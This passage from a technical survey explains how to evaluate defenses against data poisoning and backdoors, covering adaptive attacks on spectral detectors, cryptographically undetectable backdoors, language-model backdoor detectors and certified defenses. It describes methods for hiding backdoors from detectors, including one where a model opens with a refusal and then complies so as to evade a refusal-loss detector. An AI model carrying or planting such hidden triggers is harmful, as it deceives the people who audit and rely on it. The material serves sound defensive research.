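| Adap-Patch | 97.5% | 10.0%, 93.1% | 0%, 97.5% | 0%, 97.5% | 0%, 94.8% |

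Clean accuracy after the adaptive attacks was between 91.4% and 91.6%, compared with 92.0% for a network trained on clean data. The figures are averages over three runs and favor the defender, because Qi and colleagues trained networks with and without data augmentation and reported whichever result was better for the detector.

Not all of these failures come from the adaptation. Activation Clustering removed none of the Adap-Blend poison, but it also missed the ordinary Blend attack. The two patch attacks are hard to compare because they use different patches, so Qi and colleagues ran a control with Adap-Patch's triggers but no regularization images. SPECTRE removed 94.7% of that poison and SCAn removed 92.0%, while Activation Clustering again removed none. The regularization images therefore defeated SPECTRE and SCAn, but Activation Clustering would have failed without them.

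Adap-Blend needed both of its parts to evade SPECTRE. Without regularization images, SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the payload, and the attack succeeded only 9.1% of the time after retraining. With regularization images but the same full trigger in training and testing, SPECTRE removed 28.0% of the payload, and the attack succeeded 32.5% of the time. Using less poison did not work either, as SPECTRE still removed 84.0% of the poison when the attack used only 50 ordinary Blend images.

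When Qi and colleagues raised the payload to 1,000 images, their attack became much easier to detect, because the network learned the trigger strongly despite the regularization. A detector can therefore pass at 2% poison and fail at 0.3%. Testing at the top of the claimed budget makes sense for filters, because more poison usually does more damage, but an evaluator should also test a detector of this kind at a range of smaller amounts.

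The results varied more on another dataset and another network. On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, Spectral Signatures removed 74.4% of the Adap-Patch payload, while SPECTRE missed three of the four ordinary attacks and both adaptive ones. On a VGG-16 network, Spectral Signatures removed more than half of the payload from each adaptive attack. Qi and colleagues also used their knowledge of which samples were poisoned to draw the best straight boundary between poisoned and clean representations, and found that a difference remained. They left open whether an attacker who controls only data could remove it entirely.

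An attack designed to violate one defense's assumption may fail against a defense that relies on a different one. Neural Cleanse cut Adap-Patch's success rate to 2.2%, presumably because the attack's trigger was still small enough to reconstruct. Neural Cleanse left Adap-Blend at 72.4% and ordinary Blend, whose trigger covers the whole image, at 87.5%.

STRIP caught 99.0% of test images carrying two opaque Adap-Patch triggers, while wrongly flagging 10% of clean images. Qi and colleagues then made the test-time patches fainter. Attack success fell from 97.5% to 59.7%, but STRIP caught only 35.0% of the images. So at least 24.7% of the triggered images fooled the model without being flagged, compared with at most 1% with the opaque triggers. An attacker facing a test-time detector needs images that both fool the model and avoid being flagged, so the evaluator should optimize and report the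 share that do both.

### When the attacker also trains the model

Tan and Shokri gave the attacker control of the training procedure. During training they added a second network, the discriminator, which tries to tell from the internal representation $z(x)$ whether an input carries the trigger. The attacker's model minimizes

$$\ell\big(f(x), y\big) \;-\; \lambda\, \ell_D\big(D(z(x)), B(x)\big)$$

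Here $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, $B(x)$ is 1 for triggered inputs and 0 for clean ones, and $\ell_D$ is the discriminator's error. The minus sign rewards the model for confusing the discriminator, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that reward. The discriminator keeps improving at the same time, so the model has to remove whatever differences the discriminator finds.

The trigger was a white square of 4 by 4 pixels on 5% of the training images. Tan and Shokri tested two types of network on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. With an ordinary backdoor, Spectral Signatures left 0.6% to 2.4% of the poison, and attack success after retraining was at most 1.5%. With the backdoor trained against the discriminator, 47% to 69% of the poison remained and attack success was 90% to 97%. Activation Clustering reduced attack success to below 2% for the ordinary backdoor but left it at 74% to 96% for the one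 trained against the discriminator, even though Tan and Shokri assumed that the defender always picked the more heavily poisoned cluster.

These numbers are more dramatic than those of Qi and colleagues, but this attacker is stronger than the data-only attacker that Tran and colleagues and Chen and colleagues set out to stop. In this experiment, the detector analyzed the data using the attacker's model. A defender who trained a fresh network on the same images would face an ordinary white-square backdoor, which the detectors handled well.

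Tan and Shokri also tailored the attack to a pruning defense that deletes the neurons whose activity differs most between clean and triggered inputs. They ran the defense on an ordinary backdoored model to find the neurons it would delete, then retrained the model to make those neurons' activations tiny, 100,000 times smaller on one network. The difference between clean and triggered inputs shrank by the same factor, so the defense deleted useful neurons instead. Training with a general-purpose discriminator also made the model resist pruning, but it took 1,000 epochs, compared with 30 for the two clustering detectors. An evaluator who stopped after 30 epochs would have overestimated how well the pruning defense withstands attack.

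### What to measure, and a worked example

A detector gives each item a score and flags it if the score crosses a chosen threshold. The detection rate alone means little, because a detector that flags everything catches all the poison. Evaluators therefore fix the false-alarm rate, the share of clean items wrongly flagged, and report the detection rate at that rate. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026), for example, evaluates a language-model detector by its detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate.

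Comparing the detection rate with chance also helps. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested Spectral Signatures on classes of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and gave the detector the class to examine. The detector flagged 135 images per class. A random choice of 135 would have included about 17 poisoned images on average, but for most pairs of classes the detector found none. The poisoned images apparently looked more typical of the class than many of the clean images.

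Suppose a training set of 50,000 images contains 150 poisoned ones, and a detector catches 80% of them at a 5% false-alarm rate. It flags 120 poisoned images and about 2,490 clean ones, so a person checking the flagged images would see about 21 clean ones for every poisoned one. If the defender deletes them all, 30 poisoned images remain among roughly 47,400, a poison fraction of 0.06%. The defense succeeds if 30 images are too few to plant the backdoor.

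Published results with Spectral Signatures on CIFAR-10 show why we cannot answer this question from the number of poisoned images left. The first row below comes from Tran and colleagues, who started with 250 poisoned images. The other rows come from Qi and colleagues, who started with 150. The numbers left in those rows are calculated from the percentages they report.

| Attack | Poisoned images left | Attack success after retraining |
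|---|---|---|
| Small mark on the image | 57 | 2.0% |
| ISSBA, with a different trigger for each image | 55 | 1.1% |
| TaCT, with a trigger that works on only one class | 56 | 96.4% |
| Dynamic, with a different trigger for each image | 18 | 72.4% |
| CL, a clean-label attack | 8 | 40.8% |

In three attacks, almost the same number of poisoned images remained after detection, but two of the backdoors stopped working and the third worked nearly every time. In another case, 18 remaining images were enough for the backdoor to work. The figures from Qi and colleagues are averages over three runs, so one bad run could raise the average success rate by up to 33 points, but that cannot explain rates of 72.4% or 96.4%. A detector that caught 80% of the poisoned images might therefore have stopped the attack completely or barely affected it.

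The evaluator trains new models from scratch on the data left after filtering, using several random seeds, and measures attack success and clean accuracy. The same measurements on a model trained without poison provide a baseline. In one of Tran and colleagues' tests, a clean network already classified 8.0% of the triggered images as the target class, "cat", so a rate of 8.3% after filtering meant the defense had removed almost all of the attack's effect. Clean accuracy matters because false alarms can lower it even when there is no attack. In Qi and colleagues' setup, Spectral Signatures discarded 15% of an unpoisoned training set, and accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.9%.

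The 80% figure also applies only to the poison that produced it. An attacker who expected to lose four out of five images might submit 250 to keep 50. In Qi and colleagues' tests, 50 ordinary Blend images gave 69.7% attack success without a detector. But the detection rate might rise with the larger number, or fall sharply if the attacker added regularization images. The evaluator has to build each version and repeat the detection, deletion, retraining and measurement.

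### Backdoors that no detector can find

In some settings, a detector cannot avoid missing a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a company that trains a model can hide a backdoor from every efficient detector. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a loan classifier. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it reverse the decision on any application by changing a few details.

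One construction works for any classifier but hides the backdoor only from someone who can query the model but not inspect it. It uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a component that reads part of each input as a message and part as its signature, and overrides the classifier if the signature is valid. An outsider would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original.

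The stronger result holds even if the detector sees all the weights and training data. It concerns a particular kind of network with one hidden layer:

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi (g_i\cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

An honest trainer draws each $g_i$ at random from a normal distribution, keeps it fixed, and learns only the output weights $w_i$. A malicious trainer draws the $g_i$ from a distribution that looks normal but has a hidden regularity along one secret direction. Adding the key to any input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle, which flips the sign of each term and so changes the sum and the decision. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving problems about lattices (high-dimensional grids) that many cryptographers believe are intractable. Goldwasser and colleagues note that spectral detectors would also fail against this backdoor.

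The attacker in Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem tampers with the random numbers used in training, which a data-only attacker cannot reach. The theorem therefore does not prove that poisoned data can plant an undetectable backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues remark that data-poisoning strategies "likely fail to be undetectable", and cite spectral defenses as the reason. They do not prove this, and the poison that Qi and colleagues built to evade spectral defenses weakens the support for it. The theorem also covers networks whose hidden layer keeps its random starting values, and Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept for networks that continue training with gradient descent.

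A defender who knows how much the key changes an input can neutralize even an undetectable backdoor by averaging the model's output over noisy copies of that input. An attacker who knows how much noise the defender adds can design the key to make a larger change, so an adaptive test should also assume the attacker knows the noise level.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who acts only through the labels of poisoned data cannot plant a trigger rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. If the attacker's training run teaches a model to recognize the trigger from a set of labeled examples, a defender with an equally large set of labeled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too.

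Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger depended on one secret position in a list of numbers, the attacker's model recognized the trigger with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstruction was 85% to 93% accurate. When the trigger depended on all 16 positions through secret weights, both accuracies stayed near chance (50%).

The proof covers reconstructing a trigger rule from known examples, but a defender looking for a backdoor usually has none. Kaneko tried to find examples with an existing search method. It worked well for triggers made of one or two required phrases and needed roughly three times as many examples for three to eight, but mostly failed at ten. The proof also requires the training triggers to come from the same distribution as those used in the attack, so it does not appear to cover Qi and colleagues' attack, which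 uses faint triggers in training and full triggers at test time.

### Detectors for language models

Language models produce open-ended text, so detectors for them often look for odd behavior instead of a suspicious class. *ConfGuard* relies on a pattern that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call sequence lock, in which a backdoored model produces the attacker's chosen text with unusually high and steady confidence. The detector measures the model's confidence over a sliding window of words and flags long stretches of this pattern, with almost no added delay. An adaptive attack could target this assumption directly with poison that teaches a general behavior the model can express in many wordings. Testing only with backdoors that produce one fixed sentence would favor the detector.

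*Probe before You Talk* (2025) presents BEAT, a detector for triggers that switch off a model's refusals. BEAT checks whether an incoming text changes the model's response to a harmful question that it would normally refuse. Its designers tried several adaptive attacks. One spread the harmful content over two interactions so that each reply looked milder. BEAT still caught it, because it looks for the loss of a refusal rather than how harmful the reply is. Another attack taught the model to begin with an ordinary refusal before complying, and BEAT failed. The designers restored its performance by having it examine more of the response.

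Once the detector is repaired, the same attack is no longer adaptive. An attacker who knows the new length could try a longer opening refusal, though this would make the backdoor somewhat less useful. A sound evaluation would keep adapting the attack and repairing the detector until the detector became too slow or the attack stopped working, and report which happened first.

AMDET is a backdoor detector for models that link images and text. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) describes it as looking for an unusual similarity in the features of triggered inputs. In the adaptive test, the attacker knew this, controlled training, and added a penalty for that similarity. The researchers trained 75 backdoored models at each penalty strength. At a strength of 1.0, AMDET still caught 97.5% of them.

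This test targeted the right assumption and gave the attacker full knowledge and control. But attack success also stayed above 97.5% at every penalty strength, so the penalty never weakened the backdoor much. The penalty may have been too weak to remove the similarity, or it may have removed it in a way that does not affect AMDET. Raising the penalty until the backdoor began to fail, and measuring the similarity at each step, would show whether a backdoor can work without the feature that AMDET detects.

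## Testing a robust-training defense

An evaluator can count how much poison a filter or detector catches, but most robust-training defenses leave the poison in the data. Testing one requires training a model with the defense and checking whether the attack succeeds. This makes adaptive attacks slow to develop, and some designers, instead of building one, have argued that their defense would withstand it. Three defenses from 2021 and 2022 show how reliable such arguments are. All three are meant to protect image classifiers against clean-label poison, in which the attacker slightly alters about 1% of the training images. Their designers tested them mainly on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18.

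### How the defenses work

Adversarial training, the standard defense against test-time attacks, generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. Geiping and colleagues adapted this to poisoning. At each training step, the defender randomly assigns about three quarters of the batch to act as poisoned images and the rest to act as targets. The defender picks a wrong label for the targets and perturbs the "poisoned" images with five steps of gradient matching, so that training on them would push the model toward giving the targets that label. The model then trains on the whole batch with the correct labels. A real attacker takes about 250 steps, but the defender needs only five because they have the exact model, while the attacker has to use a surrogate.

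Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, proposed EPIC, which deletes examples during training. They found that about 8% of the 500 poisoned images in a gradient-matching attack were responsible for the attack's success. During training, the gradients of these images move away from those of their own class and toward the target's gradient. Their gradients also stay far apart because each image starts from a different photo.

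EPIC looks for this isolation. After 10 to 30 epochs of normal training, it picks a set of representative examples in each class, 10% to 30% of the data, and assigns every other example to the representative with the most similar gradient. An isolated image tends to represent only itself, and EPIC deletes it. EPIC repeats the selection and deletion every few epochs.

Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, relied on the fact that poison is fragile, because a small change to a poisoned image greatly changes its gradient. After five epochs, their defender calculates the largest change to each image $x_i$ that hardly affects the model's output:

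$$\epsilon_i = \arg\min_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty \le 16}\; D_{KL}\big(f(x_i+\epsilon)\,\Vert\, f(x_i)\big) - \lambda \lVert\epsilon\rVert_2$$

$D_{KL}$ measures how far the model's predicted probabilities $f$ move, $\lambda$ sets the weight on making the noise larger, and the noise limit is 16 of 255 brightness levels. This "friendly" noise stays the same for the rest of training. The defender also adds random noise, redrawn for every image in every epoch. In the main version, the random noise moves each pixel up or down by 16 levels.

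Liu and colleagues compared the three defenses on the same 20 sets of gradient-matching poison, which were made without knowledge of any of the defenses. The attacker altered 1% of the images by up to 16 levels, and the defender trained for 80 epochs.

| Training method | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 75% | 93.5% | Not given |
| Adversarial training on poison | 0% | 91.3% | 4 hours 30 minutes |
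| EPIC | 0% | 90.0% | 48 minutes |
| Friendly Noise | 0% | 91.5% | 37 minutes |

Against these fixed attacks, the defenses appear equally strong, and Friendly Noise appears to offer the best trade-off. But 20 trials is a small sample, and an attack that succeeds one time in seven would fail all 20 about 5% of the time.

### Adversarial training: an attack on the defended model

Geiping and colleagues did the most to test their own defense. Poison made on an ordinary surrogate failed against it, but they treated this as weak evidence, since changing the learning rate or adding augmentation can also stop such poison. They found that the best attack was to train the surrogate with the same defense and settings as the victim, then make the poison on that surrogate. Gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time against an undefended network, but this adaptive version failed in all 20 trials. Clean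 accuracy fell from 92.0% to 88.3%.

They also tested a setting that favors the attacker, in which the defender retrains only the last layer of a network that the attacker knows exactly. Two feature-collision attacks that always worked without the defense succeeded in at most 15% of trials with it.

Some of their other results are weaker evidence. They report that MetaPoison's success fell from 69.5% to 10%, but this was a fixed attack, because they downloaded the poison from its creators, who had built it for undefended networks. They also ran every attack from a single random starting point to save compute, whereas the original gradient-matching attack used eight. They say restarts help only a little.

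A stronger attack would have fit within the compute budget. Each trial took about eight hours, almost all of it spent training the defended surrogate and the defended victim, while making the poison took about five minutes. Making the poison from eight starting points instead of one would have added roughly 35 minutes to each trial. An evaluator could also train four defended surrogates once, in about 17 hours, and reuse them for all 20 targets.

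The defense depends on which kind of poison the defender trains against. In a separate test, Geiping and colleagues planted a backdoor by placing a 4-by-4-pixel patch on 5% of the training images. Training against patches of random noise cut the success rate of a noise patch from 70% to 30%, but that of a tiny Firefox logo only from 80% to 66%. Training against patches taken from other photos reduced both to about 26%. An attacker who knows which patches the defender trains against can choose another kind, so an evaluator should test several.

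### What gradient masking leaves undecided

Geiping and colleagues also tried including the defense in the poison optimization, applying the defender's training-time alterations at each step. This weakened the attack, which they attributed to gradient masking, where a defense makes the gradient useless for finding an attack without necessarily removing the weakness that the attack would exploit. The k-Winners-Take-All defense masked gradients in this way against test-time attacks. In the robust-training defense, the alterations depend on a random split of the batch and randomly chosen targets, so a change to the poison that helps at one step may hurt at the next.

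An attacker who knows more can always ignore the extra information, so their best attack cannot be weaker than a less-informed attacker's. If a better-informed attack does worse, the search has failed to find the best poison. We cannot tell from this experiment whether the defense has removed all effective poison or whether effective poison exists that the search could not find.

Geiping and colleagues did not find the failure surprising, because attackers who make adversarial examples also do worse when they add extra perturbations during the search. The comparison is imperfect because adversarial training perturbs images only while the model trains, so a test-time attacker's image reaches the finished model unchanged. The poisoning defense perturbs the attacker's own images, so knowing how it does this should help a poisoner more than a test-time attacker.

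An evaluator can use three further attacks to settle the question:

- **Transfer.** The evaluator makes poison on an undefended model, or one with a weaker version of the defense, and uses it on the fully defended model. If this works better than optimizing through the defense, the gradient was masked. Poison made on a defended surrogate already beat the version with the defense inside the optimization, so Geiping and colleagues were right to report the simpler attack.
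- **A smoothed defense.** During the search, the evaluator averages the gradient over many random splits and targets, or treats the defender's alterations as fixed when calculating it.
- **A search without gradients.** The evaluator makes many sets of poison, trains a defended model on each and keeps the best. The search should rank the sets by the model's confidence in the wrong label, because one run gives only a yes or no on whether the attack succeeded.

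At the training times in the table above, a gradient-free search over 200 sets would take 900 GPU-hours against adversarial training on poison, 160 against EPIC and 123 against Friendly Noise. The adversarial training result most needs this check, but it also takes the most compute to check. If all three attacks fail, masking becomes a much less likely explanation, while a single success would settle the question.

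### EPIC: an argument without an attack

Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the training procedure, the architecture and the defense, but their experiments do not include such an attacker. For the main comparisons they used poison that the creators of each attack had published, and they made the rest with existing methods. EPIC cut the success rate of gradient matching from 45% to 1%, while clean accuracy fell from 95.0% to 90.3%. It cut the success rate of Sleeper Agent, a clean-label backdoor attack, from 79% to 12%.

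Yang and colleagues argue that adapting to EPIC would be difficult, but they do not test an adaptive attack. Effective poison has to form clusters to survive EPIC, so an attacker could try to make poisoned images whose gradients follow similar paths throughout training. Yang and colleagues call this "prohibitive" and say it may weaken the attack. The attacker could also look for starting photos that lead to clustered poison. They say choosing similar photos is not enough, and leave a more careful search to future work.

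The compute part of this argument is weak. MetaPoison already approximates the whole course of training by making its poison on 24 surrogate models, each at a different stage of training. Yang and colleagues report that a 40-epoch run with EPIC takes 22 minutes, so training 24 surrogates with EPIC would take less than nine GPU-hours. An attacker could also avoid the gradient problem by making several thousand candidate images, training a surrogate on them with EPIC, and keeping the images that EPIC doesn't drop.

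One close neighbor is also enough to save a poisoned image, because EPIC deletes a representative only if no other example is assigned to it. Koh and colleagues' spam attack evaded a nearest-neighbor filter by placing poisoned emails in tight groups. The same approach is harder against EPIC because the attacker alters existing photos instead of adding copies, and because the gradients change as the network learns.

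The other half of the argument is stronger. If poison must be isolated to be effective, the images left after the defense removes isolated ones will do no harm, whatever the attacker's resources. But Yang and colleagues observed this isolation only in poison made by attackers who had no reason to avoid it. An adaptive test would have to measure isolation and attack success together to find out whether poison can succeed without being isolated.

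Fixed attacks in later papers have made EPIC look less secure. Liu and colleagues measured 24% success for Sleeper Agent against one version of it. *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025), which proposes a way to clean poisoned images, tested EPIC with 1% poison and reported success rates of 10% for gradient matching, 27% for a backdoor attack called Narcissus and 42% for Bullseye Polytope, an improved feature-collision attack. Yang and colleagues had reported 1% for Bullseye Polytope when the defender retrained only the last layer. The settings may differ, but EPIC's results vary so much under fixed attacks that its resistance to adaptive ones needs to be tested, not just argued.

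### Friendly Noise and the counting argument

Liu and colleagues accept that an attacker who knows their method could get around the friendly noise, and they rely on the random noise to stop an adaptive attack. If each of an image's *p* pixels moves up or down, there are $2^p$ possible patterns. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, which gives about $10^{308}$ patterns for one image in one epoch. They argue that an attacker would have to account for a prohibitive number of these patterns.

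An attacker does not need to go through the patterns one by one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes a method called Expectation over Transformation, which finds an attack that works on average over a defender's random choices. Applied to poisoning, let $M$ be the mismatch between the poison's gradient and the target's, $\delta$ the attacker's change to the image and $\mu$ the defender's random noise. The attacker minimizes the average mismatch, whose gradient is

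$$\nabla_\delta\, \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[M(x+\delta+\mu)\big] = \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\nabla_\delta M(x+\delta+\mu)\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla_\delta M(x+\delta+\mu_j)$$

The attacker draws *k* random patterns at each step, calculates the gradient for each and averages the gradients. The error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, however many patterns are possible. Similarly, an opinion poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate in a country of 100 million as in one of 1 million.

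Attackers already sample random crops and flips when crafting poisons. Shifting an image by up to four pixels in each direction and sometimes flipping it gives 162 versions, so 500 poisoned images have about $10^{1105}$ possible combinations in a single epoch. Gradient matching still regained most of its success when the attacker used this sampling, so a large number of combinations does not by itself show that no poison can survive.

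This weakens the argument, but it does not show that Friendly Noise fails. Averaging helps the attacker search for poison that works despite the noise, but such poison may not exist. The random noise alone is as large as the attacker's changes, and the friendly noise is added to it. If the gradients for different noise patterns point in very different directions, the attacker will also need many samples per step, which takes more compute.

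Evidence from related defenses is mixed. Geiping and colleagues found that sampling adversarial noise while making the poison could defeat ordinary adversarial training, but only when the defender's noise was smaller than the attacker's changes. Friendly Noise uses noise at least as large as the attacker's changes, so it does not meet this condition. However, when they used random noise alone as a defense, Bullseye Polytope still succeeded 90% of the time against a defender who retrained only the last layer.

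Liu and colleagues did run an adaptive test, which makes their case stronger than the counting argument alone. They modified Sleeper Agent so that it sampled random noise while making the poison, and in a further version also added friendly noise from earlier runs. Over 24 poisoned datasets, the results were:

| Attack on Friendly Noise | Success |
|---|---|
| Sleeper Agent, unchanged | 21.5% ± 8.4 |
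| With sampled random noise | 31.1% ± 9.5 |
| With random and friendly noise | 30.5% ± 9.4 |

The data do not support their conclusion that adaptive attacks "cannot succeed", which they based on the differences falling within the error margins. The measured success rate rose by almost half, to nearly a third. If the margins are standard errors, as their size suggests, the standard error of the 9.5-point rise is about 12.6 points, so the true effect could be zero or a gain of more than 30 points. Detecting a 10-point difference reliably would take at least six times as many datasets.

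The test also covered only the backdoor attack. The 0% result that makes Friendly Noise look best is for gradient matching, which Liu and colleagues did not adapt, although it can sample noise in the same way. They also do not describe training the attacker's surrogate with Friendly Noise, the step that worked best for Geiping and colleagues.

### What later attacks have broken

*Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) retested Friendly Noise with attacks that were not adapted to the defense. Each attack was run 100 times, with at most 1% of the training data poisoned and pixel changes of up to 16 levels. Gradient matching succeeded 8% of the time, Bullseye Polytope 10% and Sleeper Agent 14%. An 8% success rate is compatible with 20 failures in a row, so a score of 0% from 20 trials was weak evidence that the defense stopped gradient matching. The paper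 describes adaptive attacks on Friendly Noise as promising future work.

The paper also tested ordinary adversarial training, which held gradient matching to a 2% success rate but let Bullseye Polytope succeed 96% of the time. A defender who tested only gradient matching would have thought the defense excellent. The paper concludes more broadly that current clean-label attacks are weak, because poison with changes of up to 16 levels stopped working under a defense whose proof covers changes of only about 2. If that is right, a low success rate may reflect the limits of existing attacks.

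*Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* (2023) describes a stronger attack, designed to work even when the attacker is unsure how the victim will train. It shifts the surrogate's weights slightly in the direction that hurts the attack most, then optimizes the poison to work with those weights. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data poisoned, this raised the success rate of gradient matching from 35% to 48% when pixel values could change by up to 8 levels, and from 73% to 80% when they could change by up to 16.

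The sharpness-aware attack succeeded 66% of the time against Mix-Up, which trains on blends of pairs of images, compared with 58% for plain gradient matching. Geiping and colleagues show that Mix-Up is a special case of their own method, in which the simulated attacker overlays a faint copy of the target. The full defense trains against a much stronger attack, so Mix-Up's failure does not imply that the full defense would fail. The sharpness-aware paper tested none of the three defenses, but its attack uses little extra compute, so it would be sensible to use it when retesting them.

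Researchers have also attacked ordinary adversarial training with poison meant to ruin overall accuracy, usually by altering most or all of the training set. Adversarial training reaches about 85% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 data. When the sharpness-aware attack altered every training image by up to 8 levels, accuracy fell to about 73% with adversarial training and about 10% with normal training. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) claims to be the first to break adversarial training with such poison. These attacks alter far more data than the 1% that the three defenses allow, so their success does not refute those defenses.

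## Testing a certified defense

The EPIC and Friendly Noise papers argue that an adaptive attack on their defenses would be too hard to build. More testing can weaken or support such an argument, but failed attacks cannot show that an untried one would also fail, so a certified defense relies on a proof instead.

### What a certificate proves

Write $A(D)(x)$ for the answer that a defense trained on data $D$ gives to the input $x$. The defense has a certified radius $r$ at $x$ if

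$$A(D')(x) = A(D)(x) \quad\text{for every } D' \text{ with } d(D, D') \le r$$

Here $d$ measures how far the poisoned data $D'$ is from $D$, for example by counting the examples the attacker added or removed. The condition covers every dataset within the budget, even if the attacker knows the defense and its random seed, has unlimited computing power, or uses a method not yet invented. An adaptive attack within the budget is therefore useful only for finding mistakes in the proof or the code.

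The certified radius differs between test inputs, so evaluators report certified accuracy at radius $r$, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least $r$. The definition requires correctness because a wrong prediction can also be certified.

An evaluator of a certified defense still has to check that the proof's assumptions hold for the system in use and that the code does what the proof describes, and measure how far the guaranteed limit is from the damage real attacks do.

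### Deep Partition Aggregation

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gave the first certificate against attackers who can add or remove arbitrary training examples. The method, DPA, splits the training data into $k$ parts, trains a model on each part, and combines the models' predictions by vote. A fixed hash function assigns each example to a part based only on the example itself. For images, the hash is the sum of the pixel values modulo $k$.

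An added or removed example changes at most one vote. If $n_c$ and $n_{c'}$ are the original vote counts of the leading class $c$ and a rival $c'$, the leader still has at least $n_c - r$ votes after $r$ changes, and the rival has at most $n_{c'} + r$. DPA breaks ties in favor of the class with the lower index, so a rival with a lower index needs only a tie to win. The leader is safe as long as

$$r \;\le\; \frac{n_c - n_{c'} - t}{2}$$

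where $t$ is 1 if the rival wins ties and 0 otherwise. The certified radius is the largest whole number that satisfies this for every rival.

Suppose 250 models cast 150 votes for "dog", 60 for "cat", and 40 for other classes. If ties favor "dog", the radius is 90/2 = 45, since switching 45 votes from "dog" to "cat" produces a tie at 105. If ties favor "cat", the radius is 89/2 rounded down, or 44.

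Altering an example can count as two changes, because it removes the old version and adds a new one. Under the pixel-sum rule, making one pixel one level brighter moves an image into a different part, so the models trained on the old and new parts can both change their votes. A radius of 45 therefore covers only 22 altered images. This matters for clean-label attacks, which usually alter images instead of adding them.

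If the attacker can change only labels, the defender can do better. In the variant that Levine and Feizi call SS-DPA, every model learns general features from all the images without their labels and then trains on the labels in its own part. The rule that assigns images to parts ignores labels, so a flipped label affects one vote. Levine and Feizi report the following results, in which the last column gives the number of changes that at least half of the test images provably withstand:

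| Dataset | Attacker's changes | Models | Clean accuracy | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (60,000 digits) | Add or remove images | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | Add or remove images | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| GTSRB (39,209 traffic signs) | Add or remove images | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 photos) | Add or remove images | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Add or remove images | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
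| CIFAR-10 | Flip labels | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

Using more models allows a larger radius but leaves less training data for each. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 models to 250 reduced the average accuracy of a single model from 56% to 35%, and the votes became so scattered that the guarantee shrank as well. The undefended network in Qi and colleagues' experiments reached 92% on the same dataset, about 22 points above the 50-model ensemble. That network had a different architecture, but most of the gap comes from training each model in the ensemble on a fiftieth of the data.

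Levine and Feizi assume that the attacker can use the whole budget on each test image separately. The certified accuracy is therefore pessimistic for an attacker who has to damage many predictions with one set of poison.

### Checking the assumptions and the code

DPA's proof requires that changing one example affects at most one model. Ordinary training code violates this in ways that are easy to miss. For example, developers usually normalize images by subtracting the average brightness of the training set. The code Levine and Feizi started from calculated this average over all the images, even when it trained on a small part of them, so one poisoned image would have slightly altered the input to every model. They changed the code to normalize each part separately.

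Training must also be deterministic. Levine and Feizi sort each part before training, so the order in which files arrive has no effect, and use the part's number as the random seed. An attacker who knows these seeds gains nothing, because the proof already assumes that a single poisoned example completely controls a model's vote.

An evaluator can test this by training the whole ensemble, adding one example to the training set, retraining, and comparing the weights. Exactly one model should differ. With 50 CIFAR-10 models that each took about a minute and a half to train, the two runs take about two and a half hours on one GPU.

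The way a defense assigns examples to parts can also invalidate the certificate. SS-DPA sorts the images and assigns them to parts in turn, which gives parts of equal size. But an inserted image would shift all the images after it into different parts, so the proof covers only flipped labels. It would be wrong to claim protection against 392 added images from SS-DPA's radius of 392, even if the code had no bugs.

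Some data does not divide cleanly into separate examples. In a citation network, papers are linked, so one paper's influence can spread to others. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends DPA to such data and states explicitly how many parts one poisoned item can reach, which depends on the hash function. The number is one if the hash function assigns each link according to the features of the two items it joins. A poorly chosen hash function could make the number larger, and the radius would shrink in proportion.

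In a backdoor attack, the attacker also changes the test input, so a radius calculated on clean test images does not apply to the same images with a trigger attached. The evaluator should calculate the radius on triggered images. Even then, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning* (2023) points out, the guarantee is useful only if the trigger fails to fool a model trained without poison. DPA guarantees that limited poison won't change the prediction, but if the trigger is a sticker that covers most of a stop sign, the prediction may be wrong even without poison.

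### Bounding the loss under a filter

In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang bound the average loss of a classifier trained on filtered data, rather than certifying individual predictions. Their main case is a linear SVM protected by the L2 and slab filters.

Suppose the attacker adds poison equal to a share $q$ of the $n$ clean examples, all inside the region $\mathcal{F}$ that the filter accepts. The defender's model has the lowest total loss of any model on the combined data, so its total loss is no higher than that of some other model $\theta$ that the evaluator picks. Each poisoned example can add at most the loss of the worst example in $\mathcal{F}$. The average loss on the clean data, which is part of the total, therefore cannot exceed

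$$U(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}\ell(\theta;x,y) \;+\; q \max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{F}} \ell(\theta;x,y)$$

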